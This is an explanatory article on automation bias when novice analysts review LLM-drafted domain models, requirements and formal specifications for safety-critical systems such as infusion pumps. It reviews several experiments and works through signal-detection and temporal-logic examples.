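# Automation bias in requirements modelling and safety-critical specification with language models

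## Background: requirements models, novice analysts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Aviation researchers coined the term, and later studies examined clinicians using decision aids. Researchers have more recently looked for it in requirements engineering, the part of software development in which people decide what a system has to do. An analyst can now give notes to a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes in reply to instructions, and quickly get back a draft model of the requirements. In *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026), an experiment with 127 undergraduates, students who started from such drafts kept on average 67% of the incorrect classes in them. Analysts might do the same when specifying infusion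 pumps or flight controls, where a wrong requirement can kill.

### What requirements work produces

A specification is a statement of what a system must do or must never do, in prose, diagrams or formal logic. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024) lists the essential requirements for a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which infuses pain-relief drugs into the bloodstream and lets the patient ask for more. The pump must deliver the appropriate amount automatically, never deliver a harmful amount, notify clinicians about hazards, and stay safe when components fail. It delivers a slow baseline flow, called the basal rate, and a single extra dose, called a bolus, on request.

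Many teams begin with user stories, one-sentence requirements that name a role, an action and a benefit. Suppose a team building such a pump writes four:

1. As a patient, I want to request a bolus, so that I can relieve sudden pain.
2. As a nurse, I want to program the pump with the flow rate on the patient's prescription, so that the patient gets the basal dose the doctor ordered.
3. As a nurse, I want the pump to raise an alarm when something blocks the flow, so that I can restore it.
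4. As a pharmacist, I want to set a maximum dose for each drug, so that the pump rejects any prescription above it.

User stories describe functions in detail but give no overall view of the domain, as Bragilovski, Dalpiaz and Sturm observe in *From User Stories to Domain Models*. A domain model supplies that view in a diagram of the main things in a problem area (classes) and how they relate. Analysts draw it before anyone designs software. Most analysts use a class diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation in which a box stands for a class and a line for an association between two classes. According to *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026), the diagram leaves out implementation details such as operations and interfaces, and translating text into a diagram is time-consuming and depends on expertise.

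The usual method is to list every noun and then strike out most of them. *Deriving Domain Models from User Stories* (Bragilovski, van Can and colleagues, 2024) follows guidelines by Blaha and Rumbaugh, under which analysts discard a noun if it is redundant, irrelevant or vague, or if it names only an attribute, an operation or a role. Applying those rules to the four stories leaves six classes: Patient, Pump, Prescription, Bolus, Alarm and Drug. Nurse and Pharmacist are excluded because they are roles. Flow rate is an attribute of Prescription, and maximum dose is an attribute of Drug.

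Now suppose the team asks an LLM for the model, and the draft contains those six classes plus a wrong one, Flow Rate. The draft also has no record of earlier boluses, so nobody can use it to state a rule about how many a patient may have in an hour. The 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, from the US medical-device regulator, the FDA, lists excessive bolus administration from too many requests as a hazard. The causes it lists include a corrupted bolus history and a user who forgets earlier boluses or does not wait for the last one to take effect. The story about maximum doses does not cover this hazard, because each bolus can be within the limit while the total is lethal. Engineers look for such hazards through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, and derive safety requirements from it.

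For the most critical rules, engineers may write a formal specification, a requirement in logic that a program can check. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) works with one for infusion pumps that forbids a dose immediately after an alarm. In temporal logic, one could write it as G(alarm → X ¬dose), where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". A model checker, a program that searches the states a system model can reach, confirms that the model satisfies the rule or produces a counterexample. It checks only the rules people give it, so a pump that permits ten boluses in ten minutes can pass if nobody wrote a rule limiting boluses.

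Errors at this stage are expensive because later work copies them. A domain model can be the blueprint for a database, as Bragilovski and colleagues point out, and the starting point for generating software. If Flow Rate becomes a separate table, two prescriptions can share one record, and a nurse who corrects one patient's rate may also change another's. If no class holds past boluses, the database has nowhere to store them, and testers who derive their tests from the requirements have no reason to test for an overdose from repeated boluses. The FDA found that manufacturers had reported the origin of some pump problems as "unknown", and that later analyses traced many of these problems to design faults that the design process could have corrected. It recommends building the safety argument alongside the device, partly because this may reduce the cost of fixing an unsafe design after it is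 finished.

### Precision, recall and the missing hazard

Researchers score a domain model against a reference model that experts have agreed on. Precision is the share of the model's elements that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference model's elements that it contains. Chou, Aydemir and Dalpiaz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Large and Small Language Models*, treat precision as a measure of validity and recall as a measure of completeness. Six of the pump draft's seven classes are correct, so its precision is 6/7, or 86%. Those six are all the classes in the reference model, so its recall is 100%.

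The draft gets a perfect score for completeness even though it omits an overdose hazard, because the reference came from the stories, which never mention repeated boluses. Chou and colleagues' scoring rule would produce the same result. It divides reference elements into mandatory ones, which the stories state, and optional ones, which a reader can infer from domain knowledge. A model gets credit for including an optional element and no penalty for omitting it. This is a fair way to treat matters of taste in the camp-management and grocery systems in their data, but it would make a Bolus History class optional for the pump. If a safety engineer required the class, the reference would have seven classes and recall would drop to 86%.

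Reference models also rest on judgement. Somebody could reasonably argue that Patient, too, is a role. In *Deriving Domain Models from User Stories*, three co-authors independently identified classes and associations in nine projects. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement, 0 is what chance would give) ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 for classes and from 0.40 to 0.89 for associations. Chou and colleagues later disagreed with some of the answers for the same projects and revised the reference, which grew from 103 classes to 107. So when a study reports the share of wrong classes that people accepted, the figure depends on how defensible its reference model is.

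### Automation bias and its neighbours

A novice analyst is trained in requirements work but has little practice, and in most studies is a university student. The work is AI-first when the analyst reviews a machine draft, and human-first when the analyst draws a model before seeing any machine output.

The analyst makes a commission error, which means following an aid's output when it is wrong, by leaving Flow Rate in the model. Leaving out the bolus hazard because the draft did not raise it is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. Automation bias can cause both errors when the analyst reads the draft instead of reading the stories and thinking about the pump.

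Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. An analyst who has received a dozen good drafts and no longer compares the thirteenth with the stories is complacent. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classed both monitoring failures and biased decisions as "misuse" of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later argued in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The two are also hard to distinguish in practice, because a finished diagram with Flow Rate in it looks the same whether the analyst never examined that box or examined it and deferred to the machine.

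Anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement regardless of its source, would produce the same diagram. The analyst might have kept all seven classes just as readily if a fellow student had drawn them. To distinguish anchoring from a response to machines in particular, an experimenter would have to present the same draft under two labels, "from an LLM" and "from a colleague", and test whether analysts keep Flow Rate more often under the first.

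Over-reliance is accepting wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, which also includes handing a task to a system when one should not. It distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A questionnaire about trust would miss an analyst who distrusts the draft but submits it anyway to meet a deadline.

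What counts as a "reasonable check" depends on the time, effort and knowledge needed to find out whether an output is right. Flow Rate is easy to check, because the analyst only has to ask whether the name describes a thing or a property of a thing. The bolus hazard is much harder, because nothing on the page prompts the question. The FDA sorts the sources of hazardous situations into eight groups, from electrical faults to confusing instructions, but an analyst who has never seen such a list has to think of the problem alone. It seems fair to say that a novice who keeps Flow Rate has over-relied on the draft. This is more doubtful for a novice who misses the hazard, but fairly clear for a pump engineer who does.

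### When accepting a draft is sensible

Accepting a language model's draft can be reasonable. *Leveraging Machines to Derive Domain Models from User Stories* (Bragilovski, van Can and colleagues, 2025) found that human experts did not statistically outperform LLMs at deriving classes. This does not establish that the two are equal, but it suggests that a novice has good reason to take a draft seriously. Suppose a novice working alone would find four of the six pump classes and add two wrong ones, giving 67% precision and 67% recall. Copying the draft without reading it would give 86% precision and 100% recall.

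An analyst who deletes Alarm from the draft makes the opposite error of rejecting correct output, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) call under-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They want users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the share of output a person accepts is nearly uninformative. The copyist, for example, makes the right decision on six of the seven classes without distinguishing correct classes from incorrect ones.

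### What a reliance study has to measure

Discrimination becomes visible when researchers record a person's answer before the advice as well as after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that sorts the informative cases into four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays the same | Incorrect self-reliance |
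| Right | Wrong | Stays the same | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI-reliance is the proportion of cases in which a person correctly relied on the AI, out of all cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion in which they correctly relied on themselves, out of all cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who adopts all advice scores 1 on relative AI-reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Someone who always adopts correct advice and rejects wrong advice scores 1 on both.

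Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a stepwise procedure of this general kind. It suits yes-or-no decisions and human-first work. In AI-first work, the analyst sees the draft before drawing anything, so there is no first answer. A draft is also rarely right or wrong as a whole, and Ibrahim and colleagues single out partly correct output as a difficulty for measuring over-reliance on LLMs. Researchers therefore have to score each element separately and use the work of comparable people who don't see the draft in place of the missing first answers.

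Suppose 60 of 100 novices who receive the pump draft leave Flow Rate as a class in their models. If 55 of 100 novices without the draft create the same class, the draft accounts for only about five of the 60, and the main problem is that novices confuse attributes with classes. If only 10 do, the draft accounts for about 50. The number of accepted errors alone therefore can't show how much the draft contributed. Comparing only the overall quality of the two groups' models is also insufficient, because the group with the draft could score better on average even if most of its members kept the draft's error. A study of automation bias needs at least a measure of how much wrong output people accepted and an unaided comparison group, preferably formed by random assignment. For omission errors, it would compare how many people notice the bolus hazard with and without the draft.

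### From one setting to another

Even a study that meets this standard describes only the people, aid and task it used. Applying its findings to other people and tasks requires a further argument. If certain causes led people to accept wrong output in setting A, and the same causes are present in setting B with nothing to cancel them, then people in B will tend to accept wrong output too. This argument depends on B having the same causes, however similar or different the two settings look. It supports predictions about the direction of the effect better than predictions about its size, because the causes may be weaker in B.

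A student might leave Flow Rate in the model for several reasons. The student may not know the rule about attributes. Practising safety engineers do know it, so in that case we could infer little about engineers from the finding. Or the student may have known the rule but assumed the draft was sound and not looked closely at the box. Expertise offers less protection against that, and Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as beginners. But they tie it to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as in a cockpit, and we would need to find out whether analysts work under similar conditions. The student may also have noticed the error but seen no point in fixing it for a course exercise. That motive should be weaker when the model is for a pump that could kill someone.

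These possibilities are hard to separate using the available experiments. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were novices, so the same person could easily both lack knowledge of the task and defer to the machine. Setting B may also have checks that no experiment included, such as a second reviewer, a separate hazard analysis, or a regulator who asks for the evidence. Each of these could catch errors that the analyst let through, provided that the people doing the checking are not relying on the same draft.

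## Controlled experiments: novices who start from a model drafted by an LLM

The experiment with 127 undergraduates comes close to the standard just described, because the researchers measured how much wrong output students accepted and included a control group that received no draft. In *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers*, Bragilovski, van Can, Dalpiaz and Sturm asked novices to derive domain models from user stories. One group started from an LLM draft that maximised precision, at the risk of omitting some classes. Another started from a draft that boosted recall, at the risk of including some wrong ones.

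Students who started from an LLM-drafted model identified classes more completely only in simple projects, and few safety-critical specifications are simple. They identified relationships more accurately in both simple and complex projects. On average, they kept 85% of the correct classes in the drafts and 67% of the incorrect ones. The researchers think this reliance could help novices learn by giving them something to refine, but could also limit creativity and hinder the deeper reasoning that good modelling requires.

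### How good the drafts are

The harm from a 67% retention rate depends on how many wrong classes a draft contains. The same group, Bragilovski and colleagues, had already measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4 in a 2024 comparison. They tested three automated methods on nine projects with 487 user stories: GPT-4, a machine-learning classifier, and Visual Narrator, an older program that applies grammatical rules. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a requirements engineer, list candidate classes, strike out the irrelevant ones and explain its reasoning. A second prompt did the same for associations.

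They reported F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. For classes, the three experts averaged 0.76, GPT-4 0.53, the better version of the classifier 0.55 and the better version of Visual Narrator 0.42. For associations, with the correct classes supplied, the experts scored 0.85 and GPT-4 0.64. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 on classes was large but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine projects. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because the researchers scored each expert against a reference model that the same three people later agreed on. But the researchers deliberately chose easy domains, so GPT-4 might do worse on an infusion pump.

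The published scores imply that GPT-4 listed 20 classes for a fitness-centre system, including 11 of the 13 in the reference. For a tool that helps software teams estimate their work, it listed 19 classes, including five of the six correct ones, so 14 were wrong. The lists are fairly complete, but a reviewer would have to delete many of the classes.

GPT-4 had trouble telling classes from attributes, the mistake behind Flow Rate in the pump draft, but it handled irrelevant classes well. Novices may find an attribute listed as a class harder to spot than an irrelevant class, because an attribute that appears in the user stories looks as if it belongs, and they have to know the rule to reject it. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each class, which could have helped reviewers decide where to look, but it tended to give 100%, so they dropped the question. They suspected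 that a setting they had chosen to make its output consistent was responsible.

Using GPT-o1, a newer OpenAI model, Chou and colleagues obtained an average F1 of 0.66 for classes on the same stories, up from 0.53. Part of the rise may come from more generous scoring, since they had revised the reference models and accepted 158 synonyms for 60 classes. They also summarise the earlier comparisons as showing that LLMs perform similarly to novices. If so, a student reviewing an LLM's draft is roughly like a student marking the work of an equally able classmate.

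### What a review at these rates does to a draft

Suppose a draft contains 16 correct classes and 4 wrong ones, a precision of 80%. A student who keeps classes at the average rates ends up with 0.85 × 16 = 13.6 correct classes and 0.67 × 4 = 2.7 wrong ones. The student has removed 1.3 wrong classes and 2.4 correct ones, and precision has risen to about 84%.

By a simple count of errors, the review made the draft worse, raising the total from four to about five. The original draft had four wrong classes, while the reviewed version still had 2.7 of them and was missing 2.4 correct ones. This count covers only how well the students sorted the classes they were given. It leaves out any classes they added and any relationships they corrected, so it doesn't show that their finished models were worse than the drafts.

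For any draft, a review at these rates multiplies the odds that a class is correct by 0.85/0.67, or about 1.27. In the example, the odds rise from 4:1 to about 5:1. For the fitness-centre list, with 11 correct classes and 9 wrong ones, precision would rise from 55% to 61%, and six of the nine wrong classes would remain.

In a much better draft, with 49 correct classes and one wrong one, the same review would delete about seven correct classes and catch the wrong one only a third of the time. A novice would do less damage by copying this draft. Real students might behave differently, for example by becoming suspicious of a draft full of obvious errors and leaving an excellent one alone. But if their ability to tell correct classes from wrong ones stays this weak, reviewing becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve.

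### Weak discrimination and readiness to accept

A student can keep wrong classes because they look just like correct ones, or because the student is inclined to keep whatever is there. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each class gives the student some impression of being right, that correct classes give a stronger impression on average, and that the student keeps every class above some cut-off. Let H be the share of correct classes kept and F the share of wrong classes kept. Then:

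- Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the student can't tell correct classes from wrong ones.
- The criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A value of 0 means no leaning either way, and a negative value means a leaning towards keeping.

With H = 0.85 and F = 0.67, z(H) is 1.04 and z(F) is 0.44, so d′ is about 0.6 and c is about −0.74. The d′ value indicates weak discrimination. Someone with this d′ who saw one correct and one wrong class side by side would pick the correct one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The negative c means the students were also clearly inclined to keep what the LLM had drafted.

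These novices would gain more from learning to recognise a wrong class than from becoming more sceptical of the draft. A student with the same d′ and no leaning would keep 62% of the correct classes and 38% of the wrong ones, which in the draft of 20 leaves 9.9 correct classes and 1.5 wrong ones. Precision would reach 87%, but the student would discard six correct classes. A student with the original leaning and a d′ of 2 would keep 15.3 correct classes and 1.6 wrong ones.

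This leaning towards keeping classes may be reasonable. When four classes in five are correct, a reviewer who can hardly tell correct classes from wrong ones should keep most of them. The best criterion c for this draft is ln(k/4)/d′, where k is how many times worse it is to keep a wrong class than to drop a correct one. With k = 1, the student should keep nearly everything. The students' actual criterion would be best if k were about 2.6, which is not an absurd value for a model of a grocery shop.

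In a pump specification, a wrong element could do far more harm than a missing one that somebody restores later. At k = 10, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.6 would do best to keep only about 11% of the correct classes and 3% of the wrong ones, which amounts to throwing the draft away and starting from the user stories. So a level of acceptance that does little harm in coursework could be indefensible in safety work, even with the same analyst skill and draft quality.

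These values are only illustrative, because 85% and 67% are group averages. Suppose half the students copied every class, while the other half kept 70% of the correct ones and 34% of the wrong ones. This would produce the same averages, but the second half would have a d′ of about 0.9, and the copyists' ability to judge a class would be unknown. A teacher would want to get the copyists to examine the draft and to teach the others the rules for classes. The averages don't show how many students are in each group.

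### Is this automation bias?

The researchers describe a strong tendency to rely on the initial models, but they do not list automation bias among the paper's keywords. Connecting this tendency to automation bias in cockpits and clinics is a plausible interpretation, but several other explanations fit the same percentages.

One possibility is that the students would have created many of the same wrong classes unaided. GPT-4's typical mistakes are nouns from the user stories, and a novice who starts by listing nouns will find them too. Suppose the control group created 35% of the draft's wrong classes and 65% of its correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion of 0, so the draft would mainly have changed how readily students included a class.

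Having students draft a model themselves before using an LLM would show which errors each one makes without help. Nascimento (2025) used a similar exercise in a systems-analysis course, where undergraduates compared class diagrams they had produced independently with ones produced with ChatGPT's help. All the students used the same prompt and scenario.

The cause could also be anchoring rather than deference to a machine. Testing this would require separating an output's actual source from its apparent source, which researchers already know how to do. Mannari (2026), for example, evaluated a modelling tool for novices with the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person does some or all of the work that participants attribute to the software.

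Students may leave the wrong class in the specification because they defer to machines in particular or because they anchor on whatever they see first, and a supervisor should respond differently to each. Reminding students that LLMs make mistakes might help with deference but would probably do little about anchoring. Anchored students would need to draw something of their own before opening the draft.

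Some of the classes counted as wrong may also be defensible. Bragilovski and colleagues point out that "password" could be an attribute in most systems but a class in a security system. If a third of the supposedly wrong classes were defensible, and students kept those at the same 85% rate as the correct ones, they would have kept 58% of the classes that really were wrong. Their d′ would then be about 0.8 instead of 0.6, which is better but still weak.

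This problem is probably worst on difficult projects. In the 2024 comparison, the experts scored lower on projects where they agreed less about the classes (the correlation between agreement and F1 was 0.86), while the automated tools' scores hardly varied with agreement. Drafts might therefore be most useful, relative to human work, on the projects where it is hardest to tell which classes are wrong.

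Even so, students given a draft let about two-thirds of its wrong classes through and were only moderately better at keeping correct ones. This is good evidence that novices are poor at reviewing an LLM's draft, but weaker evidence that the cause is the same as in pilots.

The percentages also cover only commission errors. A test for omission errors would use the correct classes that appear in the recall-oriented draft but not in the precision-oriented one. If students with the precision-oriented draft missed those classes more often than the control group did, the draft would have stopped them from looking.

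### Students who prompt the LLM themselves

In practice, an analyst usually asks an LLM for the draft and can ask for changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How LLMs Aid in UML Modeling*, studied 45 software-engineering undergraduates who worked this way in June 2023, at the end of a course on requirements modelling. Each student had to model an order-processing system with an LLM's help and submit three diagrams and a record of the conversation. Forty-two used ChatGPT (version 3.5 or 4), and three used NewBing, Microsoft's chatbot.

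The first diagram was a use case diagram, which shows the people and systems that use the software (actors) and what they do with it (use cases). All 45 students connected the actors to the right use cases, but only eight (17.78%) correctly showed that a Gold Customer is a kind of Customer, a relationship called generalisation. Attributes were right in 91% of the class diagrams and classes in 67%, but the relationships between classes were right in only 24%. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs are good at picking objects out of a text but poor at working out how they relate.

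That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The study had no control group, and students of any ability may find relationships hard with or without a chatbot. The published rates also describe finished diagrams, so they don't show whether the LLM missed the generalisation or a student removed it. Comparing the LLM's last answer in each conversation with the submitted diagram would show whether the LLM or the student introduced each error. Wang and colleagues name a controlled comparison with unaided students as future work.

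The low scores for relationships in Wang and colleagues' study are compatible with the gains that Bragilovski's group found, because drafts can improve on very poor unaided work and still leave most relationships wrong. Wang and colleagues report how many diagrams met a fixed standard, while *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* compares students who had a draft with students who did not.

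The most suggestive result is that students who redrew the LLM's output scored higher on average than those who didn't. Twenty submitted diagrams that the LLM or a drawing program had generated directly. The other 25 improved the LLM's text or rough sketch and drew the diagrams themselves in a modelling tool. The redrawn sets of diagrams averaged 8.20 out of 11 points, compared with 6.94 for sets that a program had drawn from LLM-written code and 5.50 for sketches taken straight from the LLM. All nine sets that scored 10 or 11 were redrawn.

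Wang and colleagues suggest that redrawing may force a student to look at each element. But the students chose their own method, and the keener ones may have chosen to redraw, which takes more work. Seven of the 25 redrawn sets still scored six points or fewer.

### Suggestions that the analyst has to accept

A finished draft is biased towards acceptance because the analyst must act to remove a class but not to keep it. A tool can reverse this by offering suggestions that stay out of the model until the analyst accepts them. Ben Chaaben, Burgueño and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Domain Modeling Assistance with Large Language Models*, tested one such tool, MAGDA, with 30 people in Montreal and Málaga. Most were master's or doctoral students, and so more experienced than the undergraduates in the other two studies.

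MAGDA converts the partial diagram into text, adds examples from unrelated domains and prompts the LLM for related concepts. For a hospital model containing Hospital, Staff and Doctor, it suggested Patient, Appointment and Address. It repeats the prompt with the classes in a different order and ranks the suggestions by how often they recur. Users see this frequency as a confidence value, but it measures the LLM's consistency, and the LLM can repeatedly make the same wrong suggestion.

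Each participant modelled a hotel booking system, an online shop and a bank, with about ten minutes for each. The tool offered suggestions automatically in one task, on request in another and only at the end in the remaining one. The researchers used the models from the task with suggestions only at the end, as they stood before any suggestions appeared, as the unaided baseline.

| Mode | Mean time (min:sec) | Share of suggestions accepted | Share of final model from suggestions |
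|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 10:23 | – | – |
| On request | 8:29 | 21% | 33% |
| Automatic | 8:07 | 33% | 56% |
| At the end | 13:26 | 11% | 8% |

Ben Chaaben and colleagues found that assistance reduced modelling time by 18% and 22%, but neither saving is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.072 and 0.090). They nevertheless say in their introduction that assistance significantly reduces modelling time. Acceptance and contribution differed significantly between suggestions made during the work and suggestions made at the end, but the difference between the automatic and on-request modes was not significant.

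The participants rejected most of MAGDA's suggestions, whereas the undergraduates kept most of what was in their drafts. Part of the difference may be due to the need to click on each suggestion, the participants' greater experience, or the quality of the suggestions, which came from an older and weaker LLM. Only an experiment that offered the same classes to similar people in both forms, as suggestions and as a draft, could isolate the effect of the default.

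People can also rely heavily on a tool while rejecting most of its suggestions. In the automatic mode, participants rejected two suggestions in three, yet more than half of the average final model came from the LLM. An analyst who accepted 10 of 30 suggestions for a model with 18 elements would roughly match both figures. Participants rated their confidence at close to 4 out of 5 in every mode, although the LLM's share of the model ranged from 8% to 56%.

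The researchers did not score whether the accepted suggestions were correct, so the study can't show over-reliance. They also examined whether the tool made people's models more alike. For each pair of models, they divided the number of shared elements by the size of the smaller model, counting synonyms as the same element. In the hotel task, average overlap rose from 0.38 without assistance to 0.49 with automatic suggestions and 0.55 with suggestions on request. In the shop task, it rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. In the bank task, it stayed at about 0.65 with automatic suggestions and fell to 0.50 with suggestions on request. Ben Chaaben and colleagues reasonably decline to conclude that assistance restricts creativity.

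The hotel result would matter more for safety work if larger studies confirmed it. Organisations often ask a second analyst to work independently, hoping that the two will not overlook the same hazard. If both use the same assistant and their models converge, the second analyst adds less protection than the organisation thinks.

### Older models and newer ones

The LLMs in these studies are old. MAGDA ran on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and Wang's students used the chatbots of mid-2023. Researchers have since tested LLMs up to GPT-5 on extracting domain models from requirements, according to *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code*, and several groups have found that splitting the task into smaller steps gives better results. Better prompting has not removed the need for review. *Leveraging LLMs for Domain Modeling*, which compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1, found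 problems that persisted with both LLMs and with different ways of dividing the text, and emphasised the role of human modellers in finding and fixing them.

A current LLM would probably produce a draft with fewer wrong classes than GPT-4 did, so the percentages from these studies do not predict how many errors will reach a specification today. They measure how well novices review a draft, and using a better LLM does not teach a novice the difference between a class and an attribute. Better drafts also make reviewing harder to study, because if a draft of fifty classes contains only one error, experimenters will have to plant more to find out whether reviewers are still checking.

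## Controlled experiments: checking requirements and formal specifications

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer-engineering undergraduates in Florence to find defects in the requirements for two video games. The experiment used an LLM to help reviewers inspect the requirements, not to draft them. Of the 40 requirements for Arkanoid, 21 were defective, as were 19 of the 39 for Snake. One of the researchers had added defects to existing documents so that all nine types under study appeared.

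The defects were "requirements smells", wordings that may cause trouble later. They ranged from weak verbs such as "may" to pairs of requirements with contradictory numbers. In a pump specification, "the pump may stop when the line is blocked" and two different maximum doses for the same drug would both be smells. Some smells are harmless, so a student who missed one had not always missed something that mattered. For example, a rule that the snake must not hit the side of the board counted as a smell because it was phrased negatively, but the researchers classed it as innocuous.

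Each student inspected both documents, a week apart, once with ChatGPT and once without. Seventeen had ChatGPT in the first session and the other 17 had it in the second. The experiment, run in May 2025, used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are much weaker than current LLMs. Broccia and colleagues measured detection by F1 score, averaged over the nine types of smell.

Students' F1 was about 8% lower on average when they had ChatGPT, and they saved no time. ChatGPT made almost no difference to how well they judged whether the smells they found were harmful.

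The evidence for the 8% difference in detection is weaker than the phrase "negative effect" in the paper's subtitle suggests. The 95% credible intervals overlap (each is the range that probably contains the average, given the data and the statistical model). Broccia and colleagues treat a similar overlap in the times as a sign of no significant effect, so they apply a stricter standard to time than to detection. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because the same students worked under both conditions and the relevant interval is the one for the difference between the conditions.

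They also report that students who began with ChatGPT gained less from practice. Detection improved by about 12% between sessions for those who began unaided. For those who began with ChatGPT, the paper gives about 7% in its results and 6% in its summary. These estimates come from a model that holds ChatGPT use constant, and the design makes them hard to determine. For example, if the percentages are treated as points, and raw scores rose by 4 points in the group that began unaided and by 15 in the group that began with ChatGPT, two explanations would fit equally well. Using ChatGPT could have lowered scores by 8 points, with practice gains of 12 and 7 points, or by 5.5 points, with a practice gain of 9.5 points for everyone. All the students also inspected Arkanoid first, so the gain from practice includes any difference in difficulty between the two documents.

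Broccia and colleagues offer over-reliance as a "plausible explanation" for the lower scores, but they did not measure it. They relied on students' own reports of how much they used ChatGPT, and their analysis does not compare ChatGPT's answers with what the students marked. F1 falls both when people miss defects and when they report defects that aren't there, so students may have trusted ChatGPT when it passed a bad requirement (an omission error) or copied its false alarms (a commission error). Writing prompts may instead have distracted them.

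### Rankings and ratings

People seem to defer less to an LLM when they have already committed to an answer. In *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering* (Pir Muhammad, Berntsson Svensson and Inayat, 2026; presented at PROFES in December 2025), participants ranked the requirements of two hypothetical projects. They then saw an LLM's ranking, justified in either an intuitive or an analytical style, and could revise their own. Most kept their original ranking. The style of justification had little effect, and participants rated the LLM's accuracy and trustworthiness as moderate.

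Anchoring could explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one from the novice modellers, who kept 67% of the wrong classes in an LLM's draft. In each case, people mostly stayed with what came first, which was their own ranking here and the LLM's draft for the novices. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The rankings hardly changed, but participants became more confident in them and reported less effort. The added confidence is reasonable if the LLM independently matched a good ranking, but worrying if an analyst ranked a limit on boluses last and felt surer after seeing the LLM do the same. Priorities have no agreed right answer, so the study cannot show which case was more common, or whether anyone over-relied on the LLM.

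In a study closer to safety work, *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to derive specifications from 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law. The models produced 60 specifications in Gherkin, a format that describes each behaviour in steps beginning "Given", "When" and "Then". Ten students with training in software engineering rated 12 specifications each, so every specification had two raters. Hassani and colleagues call this a quasi-experiment because they did not assign the specifications entirely at random.

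The share of ratings in the top two of five categories was 95% for relevance, 100% for clarity, 94% for completeness, 93% for keeping each scenario to a single purpose and 92% for time saved. In 64 of their 105 written comments, however, the raters pointed out possible problems, including invented content, missing clauses and whole requirements that the LLM had left out.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the scale, whose second-best category for completeness, "mostly complete", means that the specification has minor omissions. Of the 120 completeness ratings, 23 were in that category and seven were lower, so a quarter recorded something missing. A minor omission from a food label may be tolerable, but leaving one clause out of a pump specification could remove the limit on boluses.

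Raters did catch some serious errors. One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. From this, the LLM described a system that rejects measurements taken at any other temperature and displays a warning. Both raters objected to the warning, which the law does not mention, and one pointed out that it would be more practical to calculate what the volume would be at 20 °C.

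The raters also judged whether each specification could work in practice. Only three of the 60 were rejected, two of them by just one of the two raters. The study had no answer key and no planted errors, so the number of problems both raters missed is unknown. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most consequential risk, because if a specification leaves out a legal requirement, software that lacks it can still pass every test derived from that specification. They argue that invented content is easier to catch because reviewers expect it from an LLM.

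### A formula that allows too many boluses

Gherkin stays close to ordinary English, whereas a formal specification can look right and mean something else. Suppose a pump must deliver exactly one bolus during a self-test, and an LLM proposes this formula:

F(bolus ∧ X G ¬bolus)

F means "at some step, now or later" and ∧ means "and". As before, X means "at the next step" and G means "at every step". A reviewer might read the formula as "at some point the pump gives a bolus, and after that it never gives another", which sounds like exactly one bolus.

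Suppose the pump gives a bolus at steps 1, 3 and 5 and none afterwards. F requires only that the part in brackets be true at some step. It is true at step 5, because the pump gives a bolus then and none from step 6 onwards, so the formula is true even though the patient has had three boluses. The formula requires only that there be a last bolus, so a pump that gives ten and then stops also satisfies it.

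The correct formula also rules out earlier boluses:

¬bolus U (bolus ∧ X G ¬bolus)

U means "until", so the pump must give no bolus until its last one. In the same run, the last bolus is at step 5, so the boluses at steps 1 and 3 make the formula false. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) presents the same right and wrong formulas for a blue light that turns on exactly once.

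A model checker would not expose the mistake. Amster (2026) points out in *claimcheck* that a machine-checked proof of something narrower than the request is worthless but passes every check.

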